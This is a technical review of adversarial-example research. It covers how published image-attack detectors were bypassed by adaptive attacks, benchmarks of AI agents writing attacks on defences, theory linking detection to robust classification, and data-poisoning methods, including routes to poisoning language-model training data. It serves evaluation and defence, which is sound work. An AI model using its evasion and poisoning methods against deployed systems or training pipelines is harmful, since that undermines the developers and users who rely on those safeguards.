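| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra "outlier" class | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network that examines the picture | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
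| Second network that examines internal features | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Agreement between randomised copies | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Agreement between randomised copies | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The third row shows the detector by Metzen and colleagues, which caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM but only 81% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's stronger method. It also flagged 28% of clean pictures.

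Some detectors relied on a quirk of the digit images. One used PCA to detect attacked digits by their differences from clean ones in the directions in which clean digits hardly vary. These directions correspond mostly to pixels at the border, which are almost always black in clean digits, while ordinary attacks leave faint values there. The difference between clean and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. Even on the digits, an attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged.

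Statistical tests on internal features or whole batches had similar weaknesses. Evading a detector based on kernel density estimation required noticeably larger changes on digits. On CIFAR-10, however, the detector rated 80% of attacked pictures as more typical than the originals. The MMD test failed to flag even a batch of 100 digits altered by the stronger attack. It also missed an attack on the entire CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures.

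The most effective detector switched off random parts of the network many times and checked whether the predictions agreed. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, and would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. The attack failed because the detector's suspicion score varied over several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting worked. They then searched for a picture that many randomised copies of the network would all give the same wrong label, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

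On CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times as large to get past this detector, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. They judged the altered pictures indistinguishable from the originals. But the change was about 5 brightness levels per value, and viewers in Redgrave and Czajka's bird study flagged most pictures with changes of up to 4 levels.

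Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. Some of the weaknesses may come from the rebuilt versions, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because later researchers who had the original code got similar results.

### Informed tests that missed the weakness

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that designers tested almost no defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors. They got past all thirteen using techniques that were already well known, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

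One of the detectors, *The Odds Are Odd*, added random noise to a picture and rejected it if the classifier's scores changed suspiciously. Its designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% at a budget of 8/255. This method catches ordinary attacks easily because PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop right beside the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered pictures so that their scores matched those of a clean picture from another class, which are neither abnormally confident nor right beside the boundary. Detection fell to 17% in one version of the detector and 10% in another, and then to zero once the attack also took the noise into account.

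Another defence used a separate detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. The original informed attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the detector for the classifier's chosen answer had to accept the picture. An attack that aimed at one class at a time weakened the defence but did not defeat it completely. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another.

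*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes this mistake as wasting the perturbation budget, because the attack keeps lowering a suspicion score that is already low enough while the classifier still gives the correct label. The paper's method has two requirements, fooling the classifier and keeping the suspicion score low. At each step it works only on the one the picture does not yet meet, and avoids undoing progress on the other. The paper tests the method on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at a false positive rate of 5%. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness levels.

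| Detector | Designers' test | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypots, weak spots planted to lure attacks | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Network trained on internal activity | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Comparison with a classifier that sees a transformed copy | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

The honeypot detector had an AUC of 99.4% against the simple FGSM attack, so it would have looked nearly perfect if tested only with that attack. The result for the steganalysis detector is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a different final classifier and used the simpler of its two sets of measurements.

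### Signs of a weak test

Testing a detector against existing attacks cannot establish that it is robust, however many attacks are used. Tramèr and colleagues point out that someone can build a fragile defence to stop any given attack. This applies even to adaptive attacks if they were designed for a different defence.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) relies on an existing attack, OARS, to test a detector that looks for suspicious sequences of queries. OARS targets detectors of this kind, but it succeeded here only by adding a lot of noise. The paper then argues that any other adaptive attack would need similarly large changes. The experiment supports this claim for OARS, but an attack designed around this detector's own rules might succeed with less noise.

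Another warning sign is an informed attack that does little better than an unaware one. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this in a defence that blended each input with other pictures before classifying it. The classifier's reported accuracy was 63% under unaware attack and about 57% under informed attack. When they included the blending in each step of their own attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the same classifier's 42.5% without the defence.

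Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer six checks for telling a failed search from real robustness:

- Is the gradient zero or impossible to compute?
- Do tiny random changes to the picture make the loss jump around?
- Did the software find an adversarial example during the search and then discard it?
- Was the loss still falling when the search stopped?
- Did the attack fool a simplified stand-in for the defended model but not the model itself?
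- Does the attack fail even with an unlimited budget?

The last check puts no limit on the change, so an attacker could turn the panda into a real photograph of a gibbon. If the search still finds nothing, the search must be at fault. Pintor and colleagues found the third problem in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. The code returned the last picture of the search even when an earlier one had worked.

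Pintor and co-authors applied the checks to a detector from the 2019 paper *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. The original attack had left out the standard practice of keeping each move the same size, so it hardly changed the picture when the classifier was confident. Fixing this and doubling the number of moves to 100 cut robust accuracy from 77% to 1%. Repairs to the attack on another detector, Deep Neural Rejection, which Pintor's co-author Angelo Sotgiu had helped design, cut robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. Each test used only 100 pictures, but the drops are far too large to be chance. Passing all six checks does not prove that a detector is robust, since they cover only known ways for an attack to fail.

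Randomness in a detector makes it harder to recognise when the detector is vulnerable to informed attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) retested several defences against adversarial patches. Informed attacks easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on PAD, which relies on properties that patches generally share. DIFFender, a defence built on a diffusion model, also resisted them fairly well, partly because the model's randomness made attacks hard to optimise. That randomness may provide real protection, but Tramèr and colleagues broke several randomised defences by averaging over the randomness, so DIFFender's result is less reassuring than PAD's.

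A single summary score, such as accuracy, can also hide a poor result. Suppose half the test pictures are clean. A detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms is right 60% of the time, and so is one that catches 90% of attacks but flags 70% of clean pictures. The first might be useful as a filter, but the second would be useless in almost any service. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report, at a minimum, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

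Scoring attacks separately can make a model look more robust than it is. If two attacks each fool the model on half of the pictures, but on different halves, each gives a robust accuracy of 50%, even though an attacker who can try both succeeds on every picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends using the result of the best attack on each picture.

Test results also depend on the choice of budget and norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) found that rankings of defences at a single budget are brittle, and instead scores each defence on its whole curve of robustness against perturbation size. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing system, reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten models when it considers the worst case over several norms.

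In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) found that 12 of 14 published detection claims implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than any known, which makes those claims suspicious.

### AI agents as testers

Designing a new attack for every detector takes expert time, which helps explain why so many tests were weak. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could do this work. They had in mind fixed collections of attacks such as AutoAttack. It only partly succeeded against two defences that they had broken completely, and researchers could not apply it directly to detectors. AI agents differ from these collections because they can read a defence's code and write an attack to suit it.

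*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could attack defences. It used 51 implementations of published defences, including some detectors, and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures within that budget. It succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

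In the tests from March 2025, the agent that did best against the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the published defences. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

Much of the difficulty came from old and untidy software, and failures of that kind are little evidence of how robust the defences are. In half of the best agent's 40 failures, it never began an attack because it could not get the defence running in a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

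The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published that July, reports higher scores. A group of agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and agents have become much more capable since, so the scores probably understate what is possible now.

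Related work suggests the same, although it does not test image detectors. *AIRTBench* (2025) tested models on puzzles about attacking machine-learning systems. The best model succeeded 46.9% of the time, but most models failed every attempt at evading an audio classifier. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three published defences for language models and wrote attacks that raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. By March 2026, agents were inventing attack algorithms without human help. According to *Claudini* (2026), these outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models.

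Automated checks on the tests have improved as well. *Auto-ART* detected 11 of 12 known cases in which a defence had hidden its gradient from the attacker. It is now reasonable to expect developers to have agents attack a new detector before publishing it, and to repeat the test as the agents improve. Attackers can use the same tools, so it is harder to justify assuming that a real attacker will not study the detector.

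### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector does withstand informed attackers, catching 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. A service uses it to check a million pictures a day, ten of which are attacks. On an average day, the detector flags 9.5 of the attacks and 1% of the clean pictures, or about 10,000, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

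In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Catching more attacks barely helps. Even if T rose to 100%, only one alarm in about 1,000 would be real, because nearly all of the alarms come from clean pictures. To make half of the alarms real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives

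F = πT / (1 − π) = 0.00001 × 0.95 / 0.99999 ≈ 0.0000095.

This is a false positive rate of about one in 100,000, roughly a thousand times lower than the detector's 1%. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about one in a million.

Raising the threshold enough to reach a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would make the detector miss many more attacks. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and attacked pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for the detector to catch 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Its AUC would be about 99.7%, which most papers would present as an excellent result. But at the threshold where half of its alarms are real, it would catch only about 29% of attacks. Each day, the service would get about three real alarms and three false ones, and miss seven attacks.

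Such a low false positive rate is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 clean pictures with no false alarms. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. A detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would raise 300 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 33 would be real.

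Having people check every alarm is a poor solution. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 alarms a day would take 83 hours to review, and the reviewers would probably still miss many of the attacks.

Requiring a second detector to agree would help more if the two made independent mistakes. Two detectors like the one above would then have a joint false positive rate of one in 10,000 and a joint detection rate of about 90%, so one alarm in 12 would be real. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, though, because an unusual but harmless picture can trigger both. An informed attacker would also have an easier task, since evading either detector would be enough.

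Checking fewer pictures may be more effective. Suppose the service could use account histories to narrow the million pictures to 1,000 that still included all ten attacks. The original detector would then raise 9.5 real alarms and 9.9 false ones, so about half would be real. But this works only if the attackers' accounts look suspicious, and an account that uploads a single finished picture may not.

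## Checking a detection claim against what theory allows

Designing a strong attack on a new detector takes time, but a reader can often judge a detection claim with simple arithmetic. In 2022 Tramèr proved that detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. A claim about a detector therefore implies a claim about how robust a classifier can be, which the reader can compare with years of measurements.

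### How a detector becomes a classifier

The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as a single system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a picture at distance ε if it labels the clean picture correctly and never gives a wrong label to a version altered by ε or less. It may reject the altered versions but not the clean picture, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would count as robust. The system's robust accuracy with detection is the share of pictures on which it is robust.

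Suppose this share is 80% at distance ε. Tramèr shows how to turn the system into a classifier that never rejects anything and has a robust accuracy of at least 80% at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

- If the system gives the input a label, the classifier uses that label.
- If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the system accepts, and uses that input's label.
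- If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses.

To see why this works, take a clean picture x on which the system is robust at distance ε, and an altered version x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search cannot fail, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find some other picture x′ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

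d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance between two pictures. So x′ is also within ε of the clean picture, where the system never gives a wrong label.

Suppose each input is a single number, with clean pandas at 0 and clean gibbons at 10. The system labels inputs below 2 "panda" and inputs above 8 "gibbon", and rejects everything from 2 to 8. It is robust at distance 8, because an attacker can move a panda to 8 without getting it labeled "gibbon". The new classifier should then be robust at distance 4. If the attacker moves a panda to 4, the system rejects it and the classifier searches from 0 to 8. In that range, the system accepts only numbers below 2, so the classifier labels the input "panda". If the attacker moves the panda to 4.5, the search runs from 0.5 to 8.5 and could find either label. No classifier could be robust at distance 5, because an attacker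 could move both a panda and a gibbon to the same point.

Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. Suppose a sender sends 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because changing one message into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer message, as when 010 is read as 000. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many, rounded down.

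The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system that is robust at ε by accepting an input only when the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker alters a picture by ε. The point halfway between the clean and altered pictures is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier, being robust at ε/2, labels it correctly. If the system accepts the altered picture, that picture must have the same correct label as the halfway point.

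This direction reduces accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose the classifier in the example switches from "panda" to "gibbon" at 5, and ε/2 is 4. The system then rejects everything between 1 and 9, including an unusual but real panda at 2 that the classifier labels correctly. Its accuracy on clean pictures is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Both constructions are far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, an exhaustive search covers 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. But they need no extra training data, so results about how much data is needed for robustness apply to both classification and detection. If no classifier trained on a given amount of data can be robust at distance ε, no detector trained on the same data can be robust at 2ε.

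### The check

Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy with detection, but Tramèr derives a lower bound from three more common figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + ordinary error).

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the ordinary error is the share of clean pictures that the classifier mislabels. The sum counts some pictures twice, such as a clean picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector flags, so the paper's actual claim may be stronger. The reader then compares the result with the best robust accuracy that any classifier has reached at half the detector's budget. Both detection rates must come from the same threshold, so the check does not work on a paper that reports only an AUC.

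In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues published a detector whose results can be checked this way. On CIFAR-10, its classifier mislabelled 5% of clean pictures. The detector missed 19% of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4.0 and flagged 20% of clean pictures. Its robust accuracy with detection was therefore at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56%, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The detector's results on handwritten digits were even less believable. The attack budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often have replaced a 3 with a genuine 8.

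The table shows this case and four others, including a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues.

| Detector | Pictures | Detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grosse and colleagues | Digits | ℓ∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
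| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| *The Odds Are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Of 14 detectors, 12 failed Tramèr's check. None of their designers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. The usual explanation is that they had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, or against informed attacks that were too weak.

A claim that fails the check may still be true, because the detector could in principle contain a real advance in classification. Passing is even weaker evidence that a claim is true. *The Odds Are Odd* passed, but attackers who knew how its detector worked later cut the detection rate to zero. The check can flag implausible claims, but detectors still need to be tested against attacks.

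Certified defences allow a fairer test of the theorem. They come with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can cause an error on a given picture, so a weak attack cannot inflate their scores. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The detector was therefore about as accurate as the classifier against changes twice as large, as the theorem predicts.

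### What current records make plausible

The comparison figures have risen since 2022. The main public record is RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its best confirmed score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, from a network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked that network first in June 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a slightly higher score against AutoAttack, 74.97%, for a model outside the leaderboard.

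The leaderboard also lists a score of 75.28% for MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. But an attack that works around this step reduces the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench reports a similar drop, from 44.78% to 42.25%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse models as the leaders on two other tests, where their scores may also be a few points too high.

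The table gives the highest credible scores and doubles each budget to show what they imply for detectors.

| Pictures | Best robust accuracy of a classifier | Plausible claim for a detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75% at ℓ∞ 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86–87% at ℓ2 0.5 | 86–87% at ℓ2 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44% at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44% at ℓ∞ 16/255 |
| ImageNet | about 62% at ℓ∞ 4/255 | about 62% at ℓ∞ 8/255 |

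A paper that claims 90% at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 would therefore imply a classifier 15 points above the record. But most detector papers use a budget of 8/255, which calls for a comparison with classifiers at 4/255, and these leaderboards have no CIFAR-10 scores at that budget. The network by Wu and colleagues gets 95.8% of clean pictures right and 75% at 8/255, so its score at 4/255 must lie between the two. A reader can get a usable figure by downloading a leading model and attacking it at 4/255.

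It is also useful to compare a detector with a robust classifier at the same budget. The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far accepted 57% of the attacks that fooled its CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255. If those attacks fooled the classifier on nearly every picture, as they usually do when a network has no robust training, the combined system was robust on at most about 43% of pictures. That result is plausible, but a classifier near the top of the leaderboard gets about 74% right at the same budget without rejecting anything.

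Robust classifiers are less accurate on clean pictures, which is one reason developers turn to detectors. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones, and none matched the best ordinary model on clean pictures. The leading robust ImageNet model scored 78.8%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. Clean accuracy therefore provides a further check on a detection claim, because the classifier in the theorem is at least as accurate on clean pictures as the detector's system. If developers claim that a detector is strongly robust with no loss of clean accuracy, their claim implies a kind of classifier that nobody has yet built.

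Record robust accuracy may not rise much further. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would level off near 90%. In a small test, they estimated that people also reach only about 90% on pictures altered to fool their best network, because roughly a tenth of those pictures no longer look like their original class. If this limit holds, a claim of 95% detection at 16/255 would be suspicious no matter how much classifiers improve.

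### Where the check does not apply

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size does not obey it. Suppose an attacker covers a square of 50 × 50 pixels in the top left corner of a 224 × 224 picture, then another in the bottom right corner. Each step changes 2,500 pixels, so under the triangle inequality the combined change could measure at most 5,000. But a single rectangular patch that covered both squares would have to fill the whole picture, which is 50,176 pixels. The check therefore does not apply to patch detectors.

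The theorem also assumes that the system sees one input at a time and does not change in response to it. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that see a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before settling on a model, and can also reject inputs. The paper proves that the ability to reject inputs could, in favourable cases, triple the size of the changes that a system using the batch can withstand. Seeing the batch would also greatly reduce the training data that a system with rejection needs. However, the paper's theoretical method may fail to find a suitable model.

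In practice, a simpler version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Palumbo and colleagues compare this with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same budget, but that classifier could not reject inputs. At half the budget, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%. The result is therefore within what the theorem allows even without access to the batch, and the main advance is that the method is fast enough to run.

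Robust accuracy with detection also hides one kind of failure, because it never counts rejecting an altered picture as an error, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CCAT, a system for handwritten digits. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at a budget of 0.4. But for 99.3% of digits, a change of at most 0.02 could make it reject the picture. An attacker could therefore use almost invisible changes to stop a service from working.

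Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than a chosen fraction α of the budget. They prove that, with the best choice of rejection rule, a classifier that is robust at (1 + α)ε/2 can be turned into a system that meets this stricter standard at ε. If α is 0, the classifier's budget is half the detector's, as before. For a detector with a budget of 8/255, the matching classifier budget rises from 4/255 to 5/255 if α is a quarter and to 6/255 if α is a half. If α is 1, every rejection within the budget is an error, and detection has no advantage over classification. Chen and colleagues also show that, for some data, no system can do better than this.

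### Whether more computation could help

The check is persuasive only if a very slow robust classifier would be about as surprising as a fast one. Tramèr argues that it would, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. Networks trained on adversarial examples can correctly classify every CIFAR-10 training image under attack, but they do much worse on new images.

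Later results weaken this argument somewhat, because computation can produce useful training data. Wu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures alone that reached 56.9% accuracy against a PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training pictures came from a generative model, the same type of network reached 73.8%. But the returns diminish quickly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. These gains also come from computation during training, whereas the classifier in the theorem does its enormous search after it receives the input.

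Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study computing power directly by limiting the size of the circuits, or programs, that the attacker and defender can use. They place no limit on how much the attacker may change an input, so Tramèr's theorem does not apply. They count an attack as successful if the defender often answers wrongly and flags the attacker's inputs about as often as natural ones.

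For two-label classification tasks that a small enough program can learn, there is provably an attack of size about S that fools every defender of size up to about √S without being detected, or a defence of size about S that works against every attacker of size up to about √S, or both. If S is a trillion, this limit on the opponent's size is about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The proof treats the contest as a game in which the defender scores points for correct labels and for flagging attacks more often than natural inputs. John von Neumann proved that such a game has a value, the average score that each side can guarantee by choosing randomly among its strategies. If the value is low, a random mixture of small attackers does well against every small defender; otherwise, a random mixture of small defenders does well against every small attacker. About √S programs of size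 √S are enough for a good mixture. Their total size is about S, which is why the gap is quadratic.

A mixture of defenders still has to be turned into a single published model with a rule for flagging inputs. Gluch and colleagues publish an ordinary trained model and toss a secret coin to choose between two rules. One flags whatever the mixture flags, and the other flags any input on which the mixture and the model disagree. Each input has only one correct label, so when the two disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

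Gluch and colleagues seem too optimistic in calling the result good news either way, on the grounds that a developer can either use the defence or stop looking for one. The proof does not show which outcome holds for a task such as recognising photographs, and it does not cover attackers and defenders of equal size. Its guarantees can also be weak. With one choice of settings, the attack makes every small defender wrong at least 10% of the time, while the flag rates for attacks and natural data differ by less than one percentage point. The alternative is a defence that either keeps errors below 25% or flags attacks and natural data at rates that differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. A difference that small would be useless in almost any real service.

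Some tasks also certainly allow an undetectable attack, if standard encryption is secure. In one example, each natural input contains an encrypted bit and an unencrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model can learn the task perfectly by reading the copy. An attacker who replaces the copy with a random bit makes the model wrong half the time, and a defender cannot detect the mismatch without breaking the encryption. Real photographs don't contain encrypted labels like this, but the example shows that more data or a better detector cannot always solve the problem.

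The result is different for generative tasks, in which a question can have many valid answers. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task in which a defender that computes after seeing the input provably does better than any fixed model of limited size. Each question contains the state of a long calculation that parallel computing cannot substantially speed up. If that state is at step ℓ, a valid answer must advance the calculation by at least √ℓ steps, and the answer can itself serve as the next question.

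Suppose training can cover a million steps of a calculation. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it as new questions, and after about 2,000 rounds the calculation goes beyond what training could cover, so the model fails. Encryption hides how far along the calculation each question is, so the model cannot distinguish hard questions from easy ones. But a defender that can compute after the question arrives needs only about 1,000 more steps to answer it. When the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic, this task has neither an attack that fools all smaller defenders nor a fixed defence. It is still unknown whether every learnable generative task has one or the other at a larger gap.

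This advantage does not carry over to classification in the same way. Gluch and colleagues show that a classifier's defender can build the later computation into its published flagging rule, making the rule about as large as the two stages combined. They also cite a 2022 study of image classifiers that do extra computation on each input. None of the defences tested in that study did better than static ones against informed attackers.

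Gluch and colleagues cite experiments in which longer reasoning made language models more robust to many attacks, though not when the attacker could divert or shorten the reasoning. The defender in their proof instead computes a checkable answer without relying on the trained model. The proof is therefore compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 from altered pictures.

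## How injected training data changes a model without standing out

After a poisoning attack, the picture the model gets wrong may be unaltered, and then a detector for altered inputs does not help.

### How outsiders get records into training data

Developers get much of their training data from programs that collect text and pictures from the public web. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker can leave a picture online and wait for such a program to find it. An attacker may be able to get data into the training set of a company's spam filter just by emailing its employees.

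Language models learn from web text too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set for language models. Developers also pay contractors to write data for later stages of training. An attacker might get hired as one, though researchers have studied this route less.

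Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, list three more ways for an attacker to interfere with training: data from outside vendors, outsourced training, and federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model together. They also cite a real case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users. Someone who leaves pictures online or submits files to a malware-analysis service cannot choose their labels, but a firm that trains the model for a customer can change anything.

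### Feature collision

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a fish as a dog, but cannot alter that photograph or mislabel any training data. Shafahi and colleagues start from an ordinary picture of a dog and search for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the fish photograph (the target), b is the dog picture (the base), and f gives the internal features that the network computes just before its answer. The first term pulls the new picture's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets how much this matters.

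A person who sees the result labels it "dog", which looks correct. During training, the network has to put this point on the dog side of its decision boundary, even though it lies among the fish. The target lies right beside that point, so it often ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, using 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture. They repeated the attack 1,099 times with different targets, and it succeeded every time. The network's accuracy on other pictures, normally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4. The attack worked just as well when they changed no pixel value in the poisoned picture by more than 2 brightness levels.

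This was an easy case for the attacker because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit almost any label. The attacker also needs to know the fixed layers, which is realistic when developers build on public networks.

The attack is much harder when the developer trains every layer. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned picture failed because the early layers adapted, moving its features back among those of its own class and leaving the target where it was. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned pictures made from different base pictures, each overlaid with the target at 30% opacity. This got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. A 30% overlay is not a small change, since it shifts a pixel by 30 brightness levels where the two pictures differ by 100. But the overlay is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 pictures, probably because they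 are only 32 pixels wide.

### Gradient matching

An attacker who could add the target to the training set with the wrong label could simply train the network to give the wrong answer. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) achieves a similar effect with correctly labelled pictures by altering them so that training on them shifts the network's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled target would.

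Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, taken with respect to the parameters. Let g_p be the sum of the gradients on the poisoned pictures with their own labels. The attacker takes a trained clean model, keeps its parameters fixed, and changes the pixels of the poisoned pictures to minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For a model with two parameters, suppose g_t is (3, 4). If g_p is (0.6, 0.8), it points in the same direction, so the fraction is 1 and the whole expression is 0. If g_p is (4, −3), the two are at right angles, so the fraction is 0 and the expression is 1. The expression depends only on the gradients' directions because their lengths vary greatly during training.

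The poisoned pictures come from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target. In one example, slightly altered pictures of Labradors made a network classify an otter as a Labrador. Each time training lowered the loss on the Labradors, it also moved the network towards labelling the otter a Labrador.

The attacker computes this match for one set of parameters, while training passes through many others, but the match carried over well in practice. Geiping and colleagues altered pixel values by up to 8 levels in 0.05% of ImageNet's training pictures, a few hundred out of more than a million. A newly trained network then gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. Computing the changes for an ImageNet attack took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

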